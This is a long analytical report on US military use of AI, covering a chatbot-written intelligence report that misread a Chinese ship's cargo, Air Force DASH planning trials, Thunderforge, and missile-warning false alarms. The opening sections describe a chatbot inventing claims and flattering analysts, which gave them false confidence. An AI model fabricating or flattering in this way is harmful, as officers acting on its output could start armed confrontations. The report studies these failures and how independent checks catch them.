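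The analyst had the first opportunity to catch the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts, but either skipped this check or saw nothing wrong. Research suggests that such failures are common among users of language models. Defense One (2026) reported on a study from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, which found that people spend less and less time scrutinising a model's results. They even rely on its judgement when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper in the same article found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence. If the analyst already suspected the ship, the chatbot might therefore have agreed instead of challenging that suspicion.

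A citation beside each claim would have let readers open the manifest entry or intercepted message behind it. American intelligence agencies have for years used AI tools that do some of this. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of open-source material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also prone to making things up. It is not publicly known whether the report on the ship cited its sources. Citations would have helped only if someone had checked them, because a language model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim.

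Intelligence analysts traditionally guard against a mistaken source by checking it against a second one. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that models' tendency to hallucinate makes this necessary. The report on the ship may have seemed to meet the requirement because the chatbot had used both open-source information and signals intelligence, but one model interpreted both. If it misread the manifest and then interpreted an ambiguous intercept in that light, the intercept would appear to confirm the mistake. Independent confirmation would have had to come from someone who had not seen the chatbot's conclusion, such as an analyst at another agency with records of the buyer. CNN's sources did not say whether anyone sought it before the report went out.

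Labelling probably failed too. Officials learned that AI had generated the report only when they examined it closely, so either it had no label or the label was easy to miss. A simple "AI-assisted" mark would not help much, because once analysts use models for spelling, translation and layout, nearly every report will carry the mark and readers will stop noticing it. A more useful label would distinguish between formatting the report and identifying the cargo, both of which the AI did in this case. Formatting is low-risk if somebody compares the text before and after, but the whole operation depended on the judgement about the cargo. The label could state that a chatbot had identified the cargo, list the records it used and name the person who had checked them. A blank in place of the name would warn readers that nobody had.

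The false report reached its readers, so any review before distribution also failed. It is unclear whether anyone besides the analyst read it first. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, but tools and safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The senators wrote that tradecraft standards, the professional rules for intelligence analysis, should keep every AI-generated error out of distributed reports. No review can guarantee that, because even careful, independent reviewers miss some errors. A rule requiring someone to check each important claim against the original record would be less ambitious and easier to enforce.

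CNN reported that officials "dug deeper" into the report shortly before the operation and called it off. The most important missing detail is why they took a second look. Officers may have to re-examine the intelligence before every boarding, in which case the procedure caught the error as intended, though very late. But if they checked only because one official happened to have doubts, a different person on duty might have let the operation go ahead.

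### Did AI almost start a war?

Biddle (2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the use of AI in this case could have led to human extinction because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The operation would not have happened without the false report, and an armed boarding of a Chinese ship during a war is dangerous because the crew might resist or the Chinese navy might intervene. But several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to war, and both governments would have had to decide to escalate.

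Earlier confrontations at sea suggest this was unlikely. In November 2025 American special forces boarded a ship on its way from China to Iran, seized parts for conventional weapons and later let the ship continue, according to the news agency JNS. No war followed. The comparison is only partial because the cargo came from China but the ship may not have been Chinese, and the United States was not then fighting Iran. A closer case is from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a stand-off lasting weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The intelligence was false and the Chinese government was furious, but the dispute remained diplomatic.

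The 2026 report about the ship therefore nearly led to an armed boarding. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one unnamed person's estimate of what might have followed. War was still a real risk, because troops boarding a ship can meet resistance before diplomats have time to talk. Intelligence services could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed, as they did in the Yinhe case.

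This supports the reply that people were at fault. Semafor's sources made the same argument about the Minab strike. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said after that strike that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Biddle partly agrees, since he stresses that the chatbot misled the military under direct human supervision. The reply is right about who was responsible, because the analyst chose to use the chatbot and distribute its answer, and officers chose to act on the report.

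Blaming the analyst alone, however, leaves out the people who supplied the tools and set the rules. The Jerusalem Post notes that Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put leading models "directly in the hands" of the Pentagon's three million personnel, at all levels of classification. However well the military trains them, many will sometimes trust a wrong answer, so the Pentagon has to plan for that. The chatbot also quickly produced a polished answer that drew on more material than its readers were likely to check, which a careless analyst working without it might not have done.

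How much chatbots have added to the problem depends on how often reports written with them are wrong, compared with reports written by hand. Israel National News reports that, according to one of CNN's sources, similar hallucinations had occurred before in the intelligence agencies, but it gives no figures. The inspectors general could compare the error rates by checking each claim in a sample of both kinds of report against the original records.

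## Experiments with AI-written operational plans

The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo was only describing a situation. Staffs also want software that proposes how to respond, and since 2025 the US Air Force has compared such software with human planners on the same problems. In the test with the most striking result, 97 per cent of the best program's options were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners' options. While that test was still under way, a general warned that some AI-written plans from the previous round would not have worked.

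### From a mission to a choice of plans

Suppose a Navy ship has lost power and is drifting near a hostile coast, a scenario similar to one of the Air Force's test problems. The staff begins with mission analysis, working out what the order requires, which forces are available, what the rules forbid and what they have to assume, perhaps that a tug will arrive within twelve hours. Then they develop several courses of action, such as sending a destroyer, keeping fighters overhead or jamming the enemy's radars. Some officers play the enemy and try to defeat each option. The staff compares the remaining options and recommends one, the commander chooses, and the staff writes the orders.

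| Step | What the staff does | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Finds the tasks, limits and assumptions | Extract them from long documents |
| Developing options | Combines forces, routes and timings | Generate and rank combinations |
| Wargaming | Plays the enemy against each option | Simulate enemy moves and look for weaknesses |
| Comparison | Weighs the options and recommends one | Score them against the commander's aims |
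| Orders | Writes instructions for each unit | Draft the text |

American joint doctrine sets five tests for a course of action. It must be adequate (it would accomplish the mission), feasible (the forces and time are available), acceptable (the gain justifies the risk), distinguishable (it differs substantially from the other options) and complete (it covers who does what, when, where and how). A headquarters responsible for a whole region may spend months on this planning. Battle managers, the officers and enlisted specialists who direct aircraft during a fight, do a compressed version in minutes. The Air Force's experiments concern battle managers, so the results don't transfer directly to a regional headquarters.

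### The DASH rounds

The series is called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It follows an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In a typical round, companies and a team of military programmers have two weeks to write and test software for one of them. Battle managers use the software in simulated combat at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The AI is meant to act as a staff officer that drafts plans and recommendations, not as a commander that orders the use of force, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

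The figures below come from Air Force officials, the service's press office and, for the May 2026 round, one participant.

| Round | Task | Software teams and planners | Time | Options | Share workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against a target or other object | 4 companies, 1 military team; US and Canadian planners | Decisions seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid ones | Errors "on par" with people |
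| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons and other assets to targets | 6 companies, 1 military team; US planners | People 16 minutes, software 8 seconds | People 3, software 10 | About 70% for one company |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | 6 companies, 1 military team; US, Canadian and British planners | People 19 minutes, software under 1 minute | No figure given | People 48%, best software 97% |
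| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military team; US Air Force and Space Force planners | About an hour for one task by hand, or for five or six with software | No figure given | No figure given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | Company and military teams; a crew led by a Space Force officer | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |

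*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a first round in which battle managers fought one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because the software always came second, some of the gain may have come from practice, though practice alone is very unlikely to have made them seven times faster. The official finding that machine errors were on par with human ones may mean only that the error rates were equal, in which case three times as many valid solutions came with three times as many wrong ones.

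Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who has no connection with Anthropic's model of the same name, told reporters that the machines' options in the second round "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Such mistakes take expertise to find. By the same article's calculation, the software produced options at 400 times the human rate, but Col. John Ohlund, who directs the project, told DefenseScoop that the machines' recommendations came 16 times faster. The two figures probably measure different things, but neither source explains how they differ.

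Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem, about three times as long as the staff had taken to write three options by hand. The tools therefore ranked their output so that people could start at the top. The share of top-ranked options that work is then what matters, but Ohlund gave only one company's overall share, about 70 per cent, and said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised it above 90. At least two thirds of that tool's errors therefore had one cause. A faulty rule in software can repeat a mistake across thousands of options, which a human staff is unlikely to do, but programmers need to correct the rule only once.

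The third round required whole courses of action, including support such as refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software achieved 97 per cent viability and "tactical validity", and that organisers saw no hallucinations. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

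### Why the later plans scored better

The rise from 70 to 97 per cent in two months may not reflect rapid progress, because the two rounds set different tasks, and the first figure describes one company while the second describes the best in its round. Preparation also mattered. People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, with the commander's guidance and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company that reached 97 per cent had converted all of it into a form its software could use. In the second round, by contrast, companies had struggled to combine their data sources, and some tools failed to recognise certain messages.

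The handling of weather may also have made the software's results look better. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the software had overcome the kind of error General Claude described.

The human score was low partly by design. Organisers gave the planners an hour of unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and kept them under pressure. Most had trained only for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners also had to use unclassified imitations of the systems and data they knew. Ohlund said that "the computer does not forget", whereas many of the planners forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

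The comparison also sets the best program against the typical person. Picking the best program after the scores are in inflates its result, because the top scorer has usually had some luck. For example, if six tools were each right 85 per cent of the time and judges scored 30 options from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent by chance alone. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley gives the other tools' scores, the number of options judged, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

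Luck and preparation probably don't explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent. The handicaps are fairly realistic, since a staff in a large war would face unfamiliar problems, tiredness and missing experts. The experiment provides evidence that well-prepared software can help inexperienced planners with problems outside their training, but little evidence about experienced planners working on familiar problems.

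It is also unclear how much these results depended on general-purpose models. The Air Force has not named the companies, though its warnings about hallucination imply that at least some of the tools used large language models. But conventional search and scheduling software is also suited to matching weapons to targets, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that kind of software for assigning aircraft.

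Ohlund said that none of the third round's tools was ready for operational use, and that building courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. In MASH, the combined experiment of May 2026, one tool recommended actions against a target, another matched assets to those actions, and a third added the supporting forces, according to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. The tools came from different companies, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

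Linking tools saves retyping, but an early error can make every later result wrong. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, three linked tools would all be right about 91 per cent of the time, and thirteen only about 67 per cent. People can correct mistakes between steps, though each correction uses up some of the time saved. Ohlund told DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the speed gains resembled those of earlier rounds, but the analysis was still under way when he spoke.

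### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a Pentagon project that uses AI for the slower planning done at theatre commands, the headquarters responsible for whole regions. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, chose the company Scale AI to lead it. The design combined Scale AI's agents with Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a software platform from the weapons company Anduril, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first.

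In Thunderforge, several AI agents examine a war plan, each from the viewpoint of a different military field, and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. The finished system is also meant to search internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, while the project was at an early stage, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. In the exercise, called Pacific Sentry, headquarters staff face a simulated enemy (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

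Using a model to criticise a plan is safer than using it to write one. If the criticism is wrong, officers lose some time, but they still have a plan they built and understand. As with human checkers, the benefit depends on how independent the critics are, and six agents that run on the same language model may all overlook the same weakness.

By October 2026 both commands were using the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an item in Breaking Defense. The summary reports that agents could build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that had taken specialists weeks of coding. In an evaluation by an unnamed "leading defense research organization", planning teams with the software reportedly finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. The control groups make this design stronger than that of most DASH rounds,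 but outsiders cannot check the result without the tester's name, the number of teams or the scoring method.

In an advertisement for an eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by the same 36 per cent, but the test covered only mission analysis. If mission analysis takes a third of the planning process and nothing else speeds up, the total saving is 12 per cent. The gain is much smaller than in DASH and probably more typical of staff work, in which people spend much of their time reading, discussing and agreeing.

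In May 2026 the Pentagon raised a separate agreement with Scale AI, for sorting data and supporting decisions, from $100 million to $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

### Logistics tools built during the Iran war

When the strikes on Iran began, leaders of US Transportation Command, which transports troops and cargo for the whole American military, moved data scientists from a separate building onto the floor of the operations centre to build planning tools. Officers brought them problems, and the scientists had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of a tool. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said they produced about 33 applications in two weeks, all inside the Maven Smart System (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

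One tool read the State Department cables arriving in the operations centre and summarised those that affected transport, for instance when a country had restricted flights through its airspace. Another reviewed a day's aircraft and cargo movements. Each morning the commander, Gen. Randall Reed, could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and receive a summary, including the number of late movements, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said this had previously taken four or five people several hours.

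These tools mostly provide information, but their output is used directly in planning. During the war, the command rerouted aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel over more sites. Reed credited information technology and "some 'smart' systems" with speeding up the development of options, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). He didn't distinguish the contribution of language models from that of ordinary databases and displays.

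The time savings are plausible because such software helps most with reading and counting. Errors in the count of late flights are easier to catch than omissions from the cable summary. An officer can check the count against the movement records in a minute. But if the cable tool leaves out a new overflight ban, nothing in the summary reveals the gap, and the staff may plan a route through closed airspace. Comparing the summary each day with a random sample of the original cables would show how often this happens. A tool built in 24 hours has probably had little such testing, although its programmers work beside the users and can correct visible faults quickly.

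### Security flaws in the Army's prototype network

Planning software needs sensitive data, and networks have to control access to it. DASH used unclassified data because approval for a classified network can take months. An Army review shows why such checks are needed. In September 2025, the Army's chief technology office reviewed a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a new network that a team led by Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The office rated the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo, which Reuters reported on that October.

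According to the memo, the Army could not control which users saw which data, track what they did or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could access all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. The memo did not concern an AI failure, but an AI agent with such a user's permissions would have had the same access, and nobody could have reconstructed what it had read or changed.

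The Army replied that it had since mitigated the flaws, and Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Security reviews are supposed to find such problems in prototypes.

### What "workable" leaves out

The scores in DASH describe options at the time they are written. An option can use aircraft that exist, with enough fuel and suitable weapons, and still fail because the enemy moves the target or attacks the refuelling aircraft. Staffs wargame plans to find such problems. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that in the July 2026 round the Air Force began to use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices, along with ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. This is a harder and more useful test, and it requires a score that rewards a plan for surviving several enemy responses, not only the one its author expected.

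Assumptions are easier to miss than enemy moves because they are often not written in the plan. Software that receives a table of each missile's chance of success will probably treat those numbers as facts. If the table is too optimistic, every option will look better than it is, and a judge who uses the same table will call them all workable. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, compares this to Vietnam, where Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured success by the "body count" of enemy dead. The Minab strike suggests a similar danger, because a plan to hit the recorded coordinates could have been tactically sound even though the record was wrong about what stood there.

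A large number of options can also offer very little choice. Twelve aircraft, five routes and five departure times give 300 combinations, but all are versions of the same air strike. For this reason, doctrine requires options to be distinguishable. A staff could measure the variety by removing one assumption, such as access to a particular airfield, and counting how many options still work. If none do, the commander effectively has only one plan. But software can also widen the choice. In DASH-2, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger realised that a satellite might investigate a target without putting a reconnaissance aircraft at risk, an option he would not normally have considered.

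Even a good plan can be hard to carry out if nobody at the headquarters built it. Officers who spend two days on a plan know why they rejected the alternatives and which parts must happen on time. When the tug is late or the destroyer breaks down, they can tell the commander which parts of the plan still work. A staff that picked the plan from a ranked list may have to ask the software again, possibly over a damaged network. Some of the DASH tools gave reasons for their rankings, which battle managers found helpful, but a ranking can be wrong even when the reasons given for it are convincing.

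Commanders have always approved plans that other people wrote, and they test those plans by questioning the people who wrote them. An officer who uses the time saved by software to ask such questions may understand a machine's plan quite well. Pressure for speed makes this less likely. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one project that aims for such speed. None of the published DASH results measures understanding. A simple test would be to remove the software halfway through a scenario, change one important fact and see whether the staff can repair the plan.

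## Missile warning and the problem of false alarms

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have much less time to check a doubtful answer from a machine than a planning staff usually does, because a missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour. Computers have helped these officers since the 1950s but have sometimes given false warnings. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

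The Pentagon now wants AI to help tell real threats from false alarms. Whether it would help depends on where it is used in the warning chain and what officers can still check without it.

### From a missile's exhaust to the president

Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and computers on the ground estimate how many missiles there are and where they are heading. According to Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, the current American satellites, known as SBIRS, would probably give the first sign of a ballistic missile attack. Ground radars then track the missiles once they rise above the horizon. The warning system requires evidence from both kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Because one detects heat and the other detects radio echoes, a single fault is unlikely to affect both.

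Duty officers compare the evidence in a conference over secure lines. The conference links NORAD (the joint US and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack), Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's command centre. If the threat looks real, they call a missile attack conference, which brings in the president and the defence secretary. Another conference would oversee the sending of any nuclear orders.

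| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | Infrared sensors pick up the exhaust | 25 to 30 minutes before impact |
| Assessment conference | Duty officers judge whether the threat is real | Under 6 minutes in the 1979 alarm |
| Radar confirmation | Ground radars track the missiles | About 15 minutes before impact |
| Missile attack conference | The president and defence secretary join | No published figure |
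| President's decision | The president chooses a response or waits | 3 to 7 minutes |

Most of these times are for Cold War equipment, but Hays still puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. The radars confirm an attack 10 to 15 minutes after the satellites detect it. Faster software cannot shorten that wait because the missiles must first climb into the radars' view. Submarines can fire from much closer. The coastal radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch, about as long as the president was supposed to have just to decide.

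Coverage is also uneven. The United States has closed two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia, so there might be no second sensor to confirm a missile coming from that direction. In 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south by going partly into orbit before descending.

The pressure to launch quickly comes from the missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy on the ground. The US Air Force designed its Minuteman missiles to launch within minutes (National Security Archive, 2019). A president could also wait for the first explosions, or for the attack to end, and retaliate with surviving submarines. The US government deliberately leaves unclear which it would do. Waiting makes a false alarm much less dangerous, because the alarm proves false when no missiles arrive.

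Most missile warnings are dismissed early. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Jimmy Carter, mentions some 50 to 60 Soviet test launches. Duty officers conferred and quickly dismissed such events, generally because the missiles were flying in a harmless direction.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The system automatically sent the same warning to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which at the time controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without the president aboard.

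The apparent attack was a test scenario. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says software was simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

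Officers doubted the warning within a minute. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for Carter. The infrared satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected nothing to match the launches on the screen and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could check this because the sensors sent them critical data directly, as well as through NORAD. The assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, and nobody called the missile attack conference that would have included Carter. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also made people sceptical from the start.

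Kimball (2019) writes that the alarm put American bomber and missile forces on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's memo is the better evidence because it dates from the same month as the alarm, though he had an interest in sounding reassuring.

In November 1979 or June 1980, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the June fault better, because a NORAD computer had begun replacing some of the zeros in its routine messages with 2s, so that a report of 000 missiles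 became 002 and then 200.

Bomber crews started their engines during a false missile warning in June 1980, before commanders saw that the sensors showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip. Programmers changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the error recurred three days later and the changed software did not immediately identify it.

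Brown concluded that people would always catch such errors in time. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had come during a Soviet missile test or a crisis.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

An American intelligence review later concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). On 1 September that year, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

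Just over three weeks later, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Petrov had reasons to think the alarm was false, but no proof. The system had reported only five missiles, and an attacker would need hundreds to destroy the Soviet missiles on the ground in a first strike. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only recently. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Soviet radars could not have detected the missiles for several more minutes, and when that time had passed they showed nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight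 reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket exhaust to the satellite.

In 1979 the false warning appeared on the display but not in the sensor data, so checking the sensors was enough to rule out an attack. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and Petrov had to judge the warning by whether an attack of that kind was plausible. His reasoning could also have failed, because a strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might well have started with a handful of missiles.

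### What an alarm proves

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, a sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and it gives one false alarm per million hours. Then:

chance that an alarm means attack = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

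In 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years, there would be an average of one attack and ten false alarms, so about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

Suppose a second sensor also detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and repeats only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. If officers act only when both sensors agree, the ten false alarms fall to 0.01. But if one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, a mistake about the first may lead to a mistake about the second. For example, a model that has classified a flash as a launch may then classify a faint radar echo as the missile. If this happens in half of the false alarms, five of the ten remain.

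| Arrangement | True alarms in 10 million hours | False alarms in 10 million hours | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.999 | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.998 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors, one model interprets both | 0.998 | 5 | 17% |

The sensors in the last two rows are equally good, but the rows differ in whether anyone checks the second sensor without having already decided what the first one shows. That independent check may also have been missing from the report on the Chinese ship, in which one chatbot interpreted two kinds of source.

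Assuming one false alarm every million hours is also optimistic. The American system gave four false alerts between November 1979 and June 1980, or roughly one every 1,300 hours. That was a bad period, but at that rate only about one in 8,000 alarms from a single sensor would indicate a real attack.

The result also depends heavily on the political situation. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 per hour, the single sensor's alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time, though the alarm itself would look no different. Leaders have to estimate the chance of attack themselves, and if they overestimate it, they will believe a false alarm that they would have dismissed a year earlier.

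AI software that removed nine in ten of the single sensor's false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 9 to 50 per cent. But strict filters can also discard real signals. If the detection rate fell from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the system would miss one attack in 100 instead of one in 1,000.

### Detection software and language models

The software that filters out false alarms is usually narrow. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The program estimates whether an object is a missile from features such as its speed, shape and altitude. Engineers can measure its error rate, as they can for an image recogniser, but only on recordings of missile tests and space launches.

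A language model could instead read the tracks along with intelligence reports and write a paragraph for the assessment conference, perhaps stating that five missiles were probably heading for Washington and that the adversary had moved its bombers two days earlier. Officers would not have to search several screens, but the model's errors would be harder to measure, and leaving out the word "probably" could mislead the whole conference.

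A project that the Defense Innovation Unit advertised in September 2026 seems to combine the two. The unit wants a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to keep an up-to-date picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should fuse video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and distinguish objects that fly close together better than existing tools do. It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The mention of intelligence reports suggests a language model for at least part of the work, though the unit leaves the design to the bidders.

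The software would produce alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or directly into other software. The same product is meant to support all three arrangements, although their risks are very different. A single program would also interpret satellite and radar data together, as in the last row of the table. The advertisement does not place the software in the nuclear warning chain, but the two would use some of the same data.

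Strategic Command's plans are more general. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", as Hays reports. He wanted to bring AI into the "nuclear systems architecture" and said he needed more data scientists to do it. His successor, Adm. Richard Correll, expects AI to flag signs of change long before a human analyst could spot them, and to run quick simulations for leaders, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technologies. Both men promised that humans would keep making the key decisions, but that promise does not settle how much of the information those humans see would come from a model.

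Plans are well ahead of actual use. In January 2026, Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) judged that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It mentions the cyber security of nuclear command systems as one area where work has continued.

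### Golden Dome

Automation is likely to go furthest in missile defence. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned shield for the United States with sensors and some of its interceptors in orbit. It is meant partly to stop attacks by rogue states and "decapitation" strikes, which aim to kill a country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders see a key role for AI in that command system. American forces overseas may later use it too.

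Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with automation increasing as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also warn that an adversary may learn what triggers the change. They found government contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon. They want people to write and rehearse those rules in advance. Israel's civil defence does this for public warnings, where a radar detection can set off an alert within seconds and without human approval.

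An interceptor in orbit would have to fire quickly, because it can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, which takes a few minutes. A large attack would involve hundreds of missiles at once. Their engines would stop long before most ground radars could confirm the launch, so the interceptors would have to fire on satellite data alone. Several satellites looking from different angles would give some protection, and could probably have exposed the reflection that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. But they would all measure heat, so none could check the warning with a different kind of measurement.

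A mistaken interception would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. Shooting at a cloud would waste an interceptor, but if the system shot down a Russian space rocket or a Chinese test missile during a crisis, that country might think a war had started.

### Would AI make early warning safer?

Supporters of using AI for missile warning argue that analysts may not keep up with all the data in a crisis, because the military is adding many small satellites to its few large ones. Agahi writes that AI could, for example, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or notice from odd readings that a sensor has failed. A program that looked for such faults might have caught the faulty messages of June 1980 in seconds, since the sensors had recorded no launches, though that check would have required only a rule that compared two numbers, not AI.

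Better warning could also give leaders more time. Hays argues that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more people. If software had cut the 1979 assessment from six minutes to one, the five minutes saved would have greatly helped a president with three to seven minutes to decide. The gain would be smaller when officers are waiting for the radars, and getting an alert in two seconds instead of five makes almost no difference to them.

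People make mistakes under this kind of pressure as well. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Hays cites the case as a warning against speeding up decisions. It is also an argument for better software. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and a clearer display might have saved the aircraft.

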